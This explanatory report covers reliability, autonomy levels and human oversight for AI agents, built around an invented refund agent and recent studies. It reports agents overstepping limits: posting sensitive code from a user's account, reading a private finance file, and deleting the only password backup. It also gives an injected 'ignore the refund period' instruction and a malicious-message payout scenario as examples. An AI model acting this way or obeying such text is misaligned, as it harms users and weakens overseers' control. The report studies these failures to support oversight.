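A recording of the original run cannot show what the agent would do after a refusal, because the model never received one. In that run the payment went through and the agent emailed the customer to expect $400, which no longer makes sense if the payment is refused. The agent might then correct the amount to $40, or it might try to send ten payments of $40. According to *Replayable Financial Agents*, a list of saved tool responses is also not enough if the agent makes a different call, so the test needs a rule for calls that have no match.

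A replay also doesn't measure how often a mistake happens. Twenty identical replays of the $400 refund show that the surrounding software is repeatable, but they contain only one decision by the model. To find out whether the agent makes this mistake once in ten runs or once in a thousand, the shop has to rerun the model many times. *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the model's actions match the recorded ones, instead of assuming they do.

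The word "replay" can mean quite different guarantees, so buyers should ask what a product runs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, has five modes. Its "mocked" mode reruns the original command with saved replies from the model and some tools. Its "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether the recording has the fixed software environment and seeds that an exact repeat would need. *NovaFabric* does not guarantee exact repeats for models hosted by a provider, and it treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

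Recording can also remove the model from routine work. The system in *Good to Go* lets an agent do a recurring task once, turns its steps into a template and fills in new values for later runs. This could suit the shop's monthly refund report, but it would not suit decisions about complaints, where the agent has to judge something new in each message.

### Do small errors multiply?

In a long task, even a small chance of error at each step can add up. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, use this rule for agents that work one after another. With 50 steps and a 99 per cent chance of success at each, the result is

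0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The agent would fail almost four times in ten. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would succeed 95 per cent of the time.

One error can stop a whole task, as Cui and Alexander (2026) found in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They asked six models to write code for a five-stage analysis of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, and ran 480 attempts in total. In half of them, the models wrote a separate script for each stage, and a failure at one stage prevented all the later ones from running. Gemini Flash 3 never finished the analysis this way, but it always finished when it wrote a single script.

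The models in this study could not see error messages and try again, but an agent in a loop can. If a tool rejects an order number, the agent can reread the customer's message and correct it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs 80 per cent of its mistakes (an invented figure). Errors then remain in only 0.2 per cent of steps, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises to 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90. Some steps also don't matter much; a failed attempt to read the policy a second time, for example, may do no harm.

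Errors aren't always independent, either. Gemini Flash 3 failed at the second stage every time because it made the same mistake in handling a file path. An agent that misreads the refund policy at the start may carry the mistake through every later step without noticing. When several agents act on one another's output, as in a supply chain, differences can grow from one agent to the next.

Repair doesn't help once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as sending money or an email. The shop would learn more by measuring success on complete runs of different lengths than by multiplying a per-step error rate. It should also check how often the agent makes a mistake just before an irreversible action.

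### When the task leaves the method open

The cracked kettle case has one correct refund. Other tasks have many defensible answers, and the agent's choice of method can determine the result. Sampling or rounding may still affect which method it picks in a given run. Making the model repeatable would lead it to pick the same method every time, but wouldn't make that method better than the others.

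Data analysis is a good example because researchers have studied how people's results differ on the same task. In one project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. They gave four models the football data and two other datasets, and told them exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 runs as methodologically valid. The accepted analyses still disagreed widely. Their estimates ranged from negative to positive on one question about television news and political views. The agents had made different decisions about which variables to control for, which years to combine and how to calculate uncertainty.

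The prompt also had a large effect. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search hard for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these groups, depending on the dataset. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore choose a prompt that favors it, or run the agent repeatedly and report only the runs that produced it.

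Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, looked more closely at where disagreements come from. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market, using one dataset of trades in a large stock fund. The agents disagreed much as human teams do, and often because of a single choice. For example, the question about how trading volume had changed did not specify whether to measure it in dollars or shares. Agents that used dollars found that volume rose by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent. This choice explained 95 per cent of the variation in the answers on volume. Both results can be true, because a higher share price can raise the dollar value of trading even when fewer shares change hands.

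The agents explored fewer methods than people did. None of them used an approach that 58 per cent of human teams chose in an earlier study, although Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. The choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, all the Claude Opus agents used one kind of statistic and 87 per cent of the Claude Sonnet agents used another.

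After written reviews from other AI agents, 42 per cent of the agents switched measures, but the spread of results hardly changed. When the agents saw five highly rated reports, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 per cent within the groups that converged. Much of this convergence was imitation. On the volume question, 87 per cent of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those using shares switched to dollars.

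A better remedy is to specify the choices that matter. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 figures from a study of immigration and support for social policy. Both agents matched the original results exactly when they had the original code, but almost never when they had only a description of the methods, partly because the original article did not explain details such as how to treat a missing income.

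Even when the method is clear, an agent may have to decide what counts as enough evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code answered yes in 10 per cent of runs, and in 90 per cent when it was instructed to look for supporting results, though its numerical estimates hardly changed.

Liu's new instruction was a single sentence telling agents to report a pattern only if it passed a 5 per cent significance test that allowed for everything they had tried. A rule that makes agents agree can also make them miss real patterns. False claims by Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 34 to 3 per cent, but the share of real patterns it found also fell, from 74 to 45 per cent. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell from 59 to 6 per cent.

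The shop has a milder version of this problem if its policy allows a refund, a replacement or store credit for damaged goods. The agent could offer different customers different remedies without breaking any rule. If the shop wants to treat customers equally, it has to specify which remedy the agent should offer first.

### When variation is useful

Because runs vary, an agent can succeed on a second attempt after failing the first. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4 per cent of problems per attempt (pass@1) in one harness. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5 per cent in all five (pass^5). Retries could therefore solve many more problems than a single attempt, provided that something can identify the successful attempt. The shop can't use retries for refunds, but its agent could draft several emails and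 a clerk could choose the best.

Lowering the temperature can also make an agent perform worse. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0, and its score varied just as much from run to run at 0 as at 1.0. The researchers attribute the difference in scores to random exploration. Another possible reason is that always choosing the most likely token can lead to repetitive text, a weakness Hydari and Iqbal describe.

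This does not hold for every model. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent at temperature 0.2 and 63.8 per cent at 0, a difference well within the noise. But these settings are close together, so the comparison is little evidence of what happens at higher temperatures. The shop should test several temperatures on its own requests before assuming 0 is safest.

A spread of answers can also reveal real uncertainty that a single fixed method would hide. Gao and Xiao built a system in which some agents list reasonable alternatives to a published analysis, others check whether each is valid, and a program runs them. They applied it to ten published studies at a median cost of $56 per study. The system reproduced the main result of every study, but for two of them, none of the valid alternatives gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. Gao and Xiao caution that this does not prove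 the studies wrong, since experts may disagree about which alternatives are relevant. Still, a reader who saw only the successful reproductions would have been too confident in those two findings.

The shop could similarly run an unclear complaint five times with the refund tool switched off, and send it to a clerk if the decisions differ. A unanimous result would be less trustworthy than it seems. When Gao and Xiao gave their market questions to 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, so their answers were close together even though the question was just as ambiguous as before.

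## Choosing the level of autonomy for a task

Each level of autonomy has a name and is defined by what a person still has to do. The invented shop is choosing levels of autonomy when it sends unclear complaints to a clerk and lets the agent settle the rest. Many organisations don't make this choice deliberately. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey by SANS, a security training company, in which only 41 per cent of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy. Another 39 per cent used it informally, with no policy.

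### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines each level by the role of the user, meaning whoever gives the agent its task.

| Level | User's role | What the user controls | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The plan, and whether the agent acts at all | A clerk handles the complaint and asks the agent to find the order |
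| 2 | Collaborator | Any part of the work, which the user can edit or take over at any time | The clerk and the agent divide up the requests, and the clerk can finish any of the agent's cases |
| 3 | Consultant | Advice and requests for changes, but not necessarily a way to take over | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk what remedy would be fair |
| 4 | Approver | Consent to important actions, under conditions the user can set in advance | The agent decides, and asks the clerk to confirm large refunds |
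| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent settles every case, and the clerk can read the log |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user for something at both levels. In the essay's example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. Before writing up its findings, a level 3 agent might ask what the user needs from the report, whereas a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual, bulleted document and asks only for confirmation.

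A yes-or-no question takes less of the user's time but is easier to answer without thinking. According to the essay, disengaged users may approve things they didn't intend to, and an agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval. A level 4 agent with an inattentive approver is therefore close to level 5 in practice.

The level of autonomy is separate from capability. In the essay's hypothetical example, the same model works on the same request, with the same tools and computer, at all five levels, and only the user's involvement changes.

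An agent's capability limits how high a level of autonomy is sensible. To measure this, the essay proposes an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and class it as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, they repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it reaches the threshold. Suppose the shop requires 98 per cent of refund decisions to be right, and the agent gets 95 per cent right alone and 98.5 per cent with a clerk's approval (invented figures). The test would put it at level 4, the highest level its performance supports, though the shop can still choose a lower one.

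### A level for each kind of action

The refund agent doesn't need the same level of autonomy for everything it does. It makes four tool calls per request, so a clerk who had to approve every call would face 4,000 approvals a month, half of them just for reading orders and the policy. If the agent did everything alone, nobody would check the payments.

Zeltser therefore recommends setting the level separately for each kind of action. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe software that works this way. It sorts an agent's actions into ten kinds, including financial actions, communication and code changes, and gives each kind one of four settings:

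- Act: the agent goes ahead without telling anyone.
- Act and inform: the agent goes ahead, and the software logs the action for later review.
- Ask first: the action waits until a person approves it.
- Never: the software blocks the action.

The settings depend on the agent's job. The preset for coding agents forbids financial transactions, allows code changes freely during development, and requires approval for changes to the live system. The preset for managerial agents forbids code changes and lets the agent reorganise goals freely.

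Other safety checks then examine the particular action, and the stricter result applies:

final setting = max(setting for this kind of action, result of the safety checks)

A payment set to "ask first" waits for a person even if it passes every check, and a suspicious payment set to "act" may have to wait too. More than 2,200 software tests confirm that ElephantBroker's components behave as designed, but they don't show that agents with these settings do less harm.

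Setting autonomy levels by action can miss harmless actions that combine into a harmful one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes this among its safety concerns. Reading a customer's record and sending an email may each seem safe, but together they can leak a home address to a stranger. The shop could prevent this by letting the agent write only to the email address on the order. An agent could also split a $600 refund into four payments of $150, so any refund limit should apply to the total refunded on the order.

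The software also has to identify the kind of action correctly. This is easy for a refund tool, which does one thing. It is much harder for a tool that runs any command a coding agent writes, because one command may list files and the next may delete a database.

### What should decide the level

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) asks what level of autonomy a task deserves and what verification justifies that level. An agent that pursues a goal unsupervised needs a stopping condition that software can measure, such as a web page becoming usable in under a second. The goal "improve the user experience" doesn't provide one. Similarly, a shop can give a refund agent more freedom when a decision depends on the delivery date, which software can check, than when it depends on damage to the product.

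Checking a result afterwards helps most if someone can still undo the action. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion could permanently remove a legitimate message. The organisation could require approval for deletions or have the agent move messages to a folder from which staff can restore them. The shop could also hold each refund for a day before paying it. Making an action reversible may cost less than paying someone to approve it.

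The worst case matters as well as the usual one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes level 1 as well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 to large numbers of low-stakes decisions. Most refunds are low-stakes, but if the refund tool accepts any amount, the agent could, in the worst case, pay out the whole balance of the account behind it.

An error rate measured on last year's requests applies only to similar requests. If the shop starts selling furniture, or customers begin writing in a language the tests didn't include, the shop should lower the agent's level of autonomy until it has new evidence. The essay similarly limits its proposed "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and a change to either could invalidate it.

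The person who sets an agent's level of autonomy may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. Wrongly refusing a $40 refund costs the customer $40 and saves the shop that much, at least until the customer complains. A shop that counted only its own losses would give the agent too much freedom to refuse. One remedy is for the agent to tell every customer it refuses how to reach a clerk who can reverse the decision.

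Reproducibility is a less straightforward reason to reduce autonomy. Adding an approver may not make decisions more consistent, because people vary too. Mitchell and colleagues cited mood, hunger and lack of sleep as causes. They also argued that an agent becomes less consistent as it gains control, because less of its behaviour follows code that a developer fixed in advance. They based this on reasoning and knew of no rigorous work on the consistency of agents. The tests of repeated runs described earlier mostly compared models, settings and prompts, so they don't establish whether more autonomy makes agents less consistent.

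If Mitchell and colleagues are right, hard-coding some steps would help the shop more than adding approvals. Ordinary code could read the order and the policy and apply the date limit every time, and the model would judge only the damage.

### Where the schemes agree and differ

Zeltser and Osmani both recommend giving an agent less autonomy where errors would have serious consequences, and both consider whether someone can reverse an action. Neither expects one level to suit all of a person's work. Osmani thinks it normal for an engineer to move between several levels in a day.

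The schemes measure different things, however. Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures how much the model controls the program's flow. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the output selects a branch, then selects tools and their arguments, then determines whether the program continues. At the top, the model writes and runs new code. The refund agent would have the same rank on this scale whether or not a clerk approved its payments, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would rank the two arrangements differently.

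Osmani adds a second dimension, the number of agents that one person coordinates, which limits how often each agent can practically ask for approval. Ten agents that each ask five times an hour would interrupt their user almost once a minute.

The level numbers also differ between sources. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses "Level 3" for an agent that consults its user, Osmani's guide uses it for one that pursues a goal until it meets a measurable condition, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses it for full autonomy. A team should therefore write down the rule itself, such as "refunds above $150 wait for a clerk", rather than just a level number.

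### When review is worth its cost

The $150 in that rule comes from comparing the cost of a review with the losses it prevents. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error and *r* the cost of one review. Without review, the average loss per action is *eL*. With review, it is *e*(1 − *c*)*L*, plus the cost *r*. Review therefore pays when

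*e* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes in 2 per cent of cases, a clerk catches 50 per cent of them, and each review costs $1.50 of the clerk's time. Review saves money when 0.02 × 0.5 × *L* is more than $1.50, which means the loss from an error, *L*, must be more than $150. If an error loses the whole refund, reviewing the $40 kettle refund would save an average of 40 cents, while reviewing a $400 refund would save an average of $4. Either review would cost $1.50.

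Suppose also that 900 of the monthly requests are below the threshold and average $50, while the other 100 are above it and average $300. The shop's options compare as follows:

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review everything | $1,500 | $750 | −$750 |
| Review refunds above $150 | $150 | $300 | $150 |

All these figures are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If a tired clerk catches only 10 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to $750. The shop would then save money by reviewing less, but it would do better to find out why the clerk misses so much. If dishonest customers target expensive items and the error rate on those is 5 per cent, the threshold for those items falls to $60. The shop should estimate error rates separately for cheap and expensive orders.

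The formula also assumes that clerks never block a correct refund. If they block 1 per cent of correct refunds, and each mistake costs the shop $20 in complaints and extra work, the threshold rises to about $170. The loss should also include harm to customers, or the formula will lead to too little review of refusals.

### Rare and irreversible harm

An average is a reasonable guide for ordinary refunds, because small losses even out over the shop's 12,000 requests a year, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose each request carries a one-in-a-million chance that a malicious message tricks the agent into paying out $50,000. The average loss is 5 cents per request. A clerk who catches half of these payments would save 2.5 cents per review, so by the formula a $1.50 review isn't worthwhile.

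But the 5 cents is only an average. On each request the shop will lose either nothing or $50,000, and a small business might not survive losing $50,000. The shop also can't know that the chance is one in a million. If it has processed 1,000 requests without such a payment, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), which would make the average loss $150 per request instead of 5 cents. Attackers also repeat tricks that work, so one such payment would make another more likely.

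A hard cap limits the shop's losses even if nobody can estimate how likely the model is to make a mistake. The refund tool could reject any refund that would take an order's total refunds above the price paid, or the day's total above $5,000, about twice the value of an average day's requests. If the software enforces the daily cap correctly, the shop cannot lose more than $5,000 a day in refunds, however badly the model behaves.

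With the cap and the review threshold, the shop could choose these settings:

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders and the policy | Act | Reading changes nothing |
| Refund up to $150 | Act and inform | A review would cost more than it saves |
| Refund more than $150 | Ask first | A review should save more than it costs |
| Exceed the price paid or the daily cap | Never | This limits the worst case |
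| Refuse a refund | Act and inform | The customer can ask a clerk to reverse it |
| Email the address on the order | Act and inform | The message goes only to the customer |
| Email any other address | Never | It could leak personal data, and the job doesn't require it |

### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed research, product descriptions and industry surveys, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy and safety. They expect it to increase both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, and to amplify the risks for privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

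In 1980, computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks before an irreversible action with an enormous worst case, but it has much less bearing on a task like issuing a $40 refund.

Adewumi and colleagues take the same position, partly because they are concerned about a future superintelligence, and answer six counterarguments. They too consider human oversight crucial for reducing the risks.

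Mitchell and colleagues discuss several arguments for fully autonomous systems. Some researchers think these systems would help people understand human intelligence, or compensate for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous, would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even such a system.

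According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the risks of full autonomy (level 5) may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with two possible exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. The other is a task so complex that a user's involvement makes the result worse. Developers can test for the second exception by comparing results with and without the user. Even if the agent does better alone on average, the task may still need a person to stop a rare disaster.

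Much of the disagreement depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues use it for an agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Adewumi and colleagues use it for a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. At level 5, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off. A refund agent that pays every customer without approval could be at level 5 without meeting either of the other definitions, because it writes no code and the shop sets its goal. A coding agent that asks before running each program is well below level 5, even though writing and running code is the top step of Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

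These papers therefore don't settle how much freedom the refund agent should have. It would be more useful for the shop to require greater reliability from an agent as it becomes more autonomous. If a clerk catches half of the agent's errors, a 2 per cent error rate leaves 1 per cent of decisions wrong. To remove the clerk without letting more mistakes through, the shop would need an agent with an error rate of at most 1 per cent. The required reliability also depends on how much harm an error would do.

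### What the EU and Singapore ask for

European law applies a similar principle to oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as appropriate:

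- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not prescribe a level of autonomy or require a person to approve every action. However, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses. A high-risk agent at level 5 would probably struggle to comply with Article 14, because its user can stop it but cannot override individual decisions.

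The duty on automation bias may be hard to enforce. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider could warn clerks about over-reliance, but the clerks' employer might still give them only ten seconds per case.

None of these oversight duties apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

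The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk uses such as exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and ordinary refunds do not resemble these. The shop would need to check the rules again if it also let the agent decide which customers could buy on credit.

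Singapore has guidance written specifically for AI agents. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it in January 2026 as a set of recommended measures for organisations, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should choose suitable tasks for agents, limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints at which a person has to approve what the agent does. The shop's $150 threshold would be one such checkpoint. The current version, 1.5, is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published in May and updated in June.

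Singapore may introduce stricter measures for AI agents. In October, Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that the country was relying on its existing guidelines for agents while it reviewed its safeguards. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) linked the review to the growing autonomy of AI systems.

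## Writing down assumptions and limits

The shop's settings control which actions the refund agent may take alone. They don't cover which refunds are correct or what to do when a customer's message makes no sense. The agent also needs a task brief, a short document in which the shop explains the job and its limits. The harness adds the brief to the prompt, so every limit in it is a written limit.

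### What a task brief contains

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks that each have an "authorization contract". The contract lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that lie outside it. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it exceeds its authority by using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code. If the brief had stated only the goal, the user would have no clear grounds to object.

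The researchers wrote these contracts to judge runs afterwards. A working agent also needs to know which facts it can rely on, how much it may spend and when to stop. The shop's brief might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Refund agent's brief |
|---|---|
| Goal | Decide each refund request under the current refund policy. |
| Test of completion | The customer has received one email with the decision and the reason, and the order record matches it. Otherwise, a clerk has the case. |
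| Assumptions | The delivery date in the order record is correct. The policy document is the current one. |
| Permitted actions | Read this customer's order and the policy. Refund up to the price paid if the item arrived damaged and was delivered in the last 30 days. Refuse other requests, and tell the customer how to reach a clerk. |
| Forbidden actions | Do not offer store credit or replacements. Do not open other customers' orders. Do not email any address except the one on the order. |
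| Budget | Use at most 12 tool calls and five minutes per request. |
| When to stop and ask | Ask a clerk if the refund is above $150, the message doesn't match the order, the policy doesn't cover the case, or something contradicts an assumption. |
| Log | Record any assumption you add, your evidence for it and the action that depends on it. |

The agent has no tool for contacting a clerk, so it asks by ending the run with a message, which the harness forwards.

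The test of completion should be something the shop can check in its records. "The customer is satisfied" would be a poor test, because the agent could keep sending emails or raise the refund to meet it.

A budget matters most when the agent can't find what it needs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked for a target figure that was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and kept going until it ran out of steps. A smaller budget would have ended the search sooner, but only a rule about where to look would have made the private file off limits.

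A vaguer brief might read "Handle refund requests for damaged goods under our 30-day policy." Suppose the $40 kettle took 24 days to arrive, so that the customer ordered it 33 days ago and received it nine days ago. The agent could read the sentence in two ways:

- The 30 days start on delivery, so the customer gets $40.
- The 30 days start when the customer places the order, so the customer gets nothing.

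Both readings are reasonable, and the agent might choose a different one in each run. The words "delivered in the last 30 days" rule out the second. In Yagubyan's tests, runs also agreed less on the vague tasks.

### Logging the assumptions an agent adds

No brief covers every case. Suppose a customer who bought two $12 mugs writes that "the mug" arrived broken. The agent will probably assume that one mug broke and refund $12. Its log entry could be:

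- Assumption: one of the two mugs is broken.
- Evidence: the customer wrote "the mug".
- Action: refunded $12 instead of $24.
- If wrong: pay another $12.

The last line helps determine whether the agent should have gone ahead. If the shop can easily correct the result of a wrong assumption, logging the assumption is usually enough. If the agent can't undo the action, it should ask first.

The shop can also use the log to improve the brief. If the same assumption appears in 40 of a month's 1,000 requests, a clerk should decide whether it is right and add a line to the brief so that future runs start from the same rule.

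Because the model writes the log, the log will leave out any assumption the model doesn't identify as one. An agent that counts the 30 days from the order date may record only "outside the refund period". Clerks should therefore compare a sample of logs with the trajectories, including some logs that list no assumptions.

### Scope and side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

Model developers have their own rules for situations that a brief leaves open. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The latest version, from 29 October 2026, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while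 remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

Under the Model Spec, an agent doesn't have to ask about every missing detail. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model working as an agent should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The October revision added a subsection on context, which covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could cause trouble for the shop if its agent has a memory. If a clerk once refunded a 45-day-old order as a favour, the agent may take that as evidence that the shop likes to make exceptions. The brief could state that past exceptions don't change the policy.

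The rule on scope dates from September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares the agent to a consultant working under a scope of work. The agent may act only where the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Implicit agreement saves the user from authorising each look at an order, but people can disagree about what it includes. An agent might think that a shop that allows refunds would also allow store credit, so the brief explicitly forbids store credit.

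Under OpenAI's March 2026 guidance on side effects, the model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective, avoid bad surprises and favour reversible steps. It has to balance these against finishing the task quickly and well. The October version revised this guidance, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

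Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Examples in a task brief can have the same problem. An example of a kettle delivered nine days ago adds little to the 30-day rule, but an example of one delivered exactly 30 days ago would show whether the last day counts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. In the October 2025 edition, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, tool results have no authority by default, and the later of two instructions with the same rank takes precedence. The October 2026 edition updated the chain of command, but the older one shows why it matters where the shop puts its brief. If the brief and the customer's complaint had the same rank, a customer might be able to cancel the 30-day rule by writing "ignore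 the refund period". The shop should therefore put the brief in the developer's message and give the complaint a lower rank.

These rules describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in March that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text and cannot cover every situation.

### Do agents ask, and does asking help?

Zhang and colleagues ran four models on their 286 tasks in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing the task in 31.8 per cent of runs. Across models, this rate ranged from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

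Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs where they asked first, compared with 21.6 per cent of other runs. The odds of overstepping were still 40 per cent lower when the agent asked, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work.

This is an association, so asking may not be the whole cause. The agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easy to notice. The simulated user also always replied and refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas a busy clerk might take an hour to answer or might approve one by mistake.

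An experiment on coding agents provides better evidence that answers help. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from software problems and compared agents that could question a simulated user with agents that could not. Interaction improved performance by up to 74 per cent in relative terms. But the models, which are now old, struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones, so an agent may not ask when it most needs to.

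Questions also take time. If the refund agent asked as often as the agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests, clerks would get 318 questions a month, which would cost $477 at the invented rate of $1.50 per reply. If 100 of those questions were about when the 30 days start, adding one line to the brief to answer them would save $150 a month and give every customer the same answer.

### Does it help to write the scope down?

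Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested coding agents on harmless tasks with and without a paragraph on what the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only backup of some production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding products in this example deleted the backup.

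For the main comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three different models on 76 pairs of tasks. Within each pair, only the paragraph on scope differed. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took at least one unauthorised action:

| Model in Claude Code | With the scope paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
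| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect is large, but the researchers picked these tasks by hand and regard it as an upper bound. In a broader set of 500 tasks that also varied the wording, the files and the temptations, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. A written scope seems worth including because it takes only a few sentences, but the shop shouldn't expect it to remove most overstepping.

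The choice of product made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, an open-source agent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found hardly any difference between harnesses, with averages from 18.1 to 19.7 per cent. They used different tasks and deliberately left the forbidden actions open, so the harness had less chance to prevent them. A team that wants the benefit Qu and colleagues found would have to check that its own harness stops to ask.

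### Instruction files and long lists of rules

Programmers often keep standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which a coding agent's harness adds to the prompt. The file might cover how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone. It works like a task brief that applies to every task in a project.

The evidence on these files is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on real software problems with and without such files. The files tended to lower the success rate and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. The agents mostly followed the files, which led them to read more code and run more tests than the problem required. The paper recommends including only minimal requirements.

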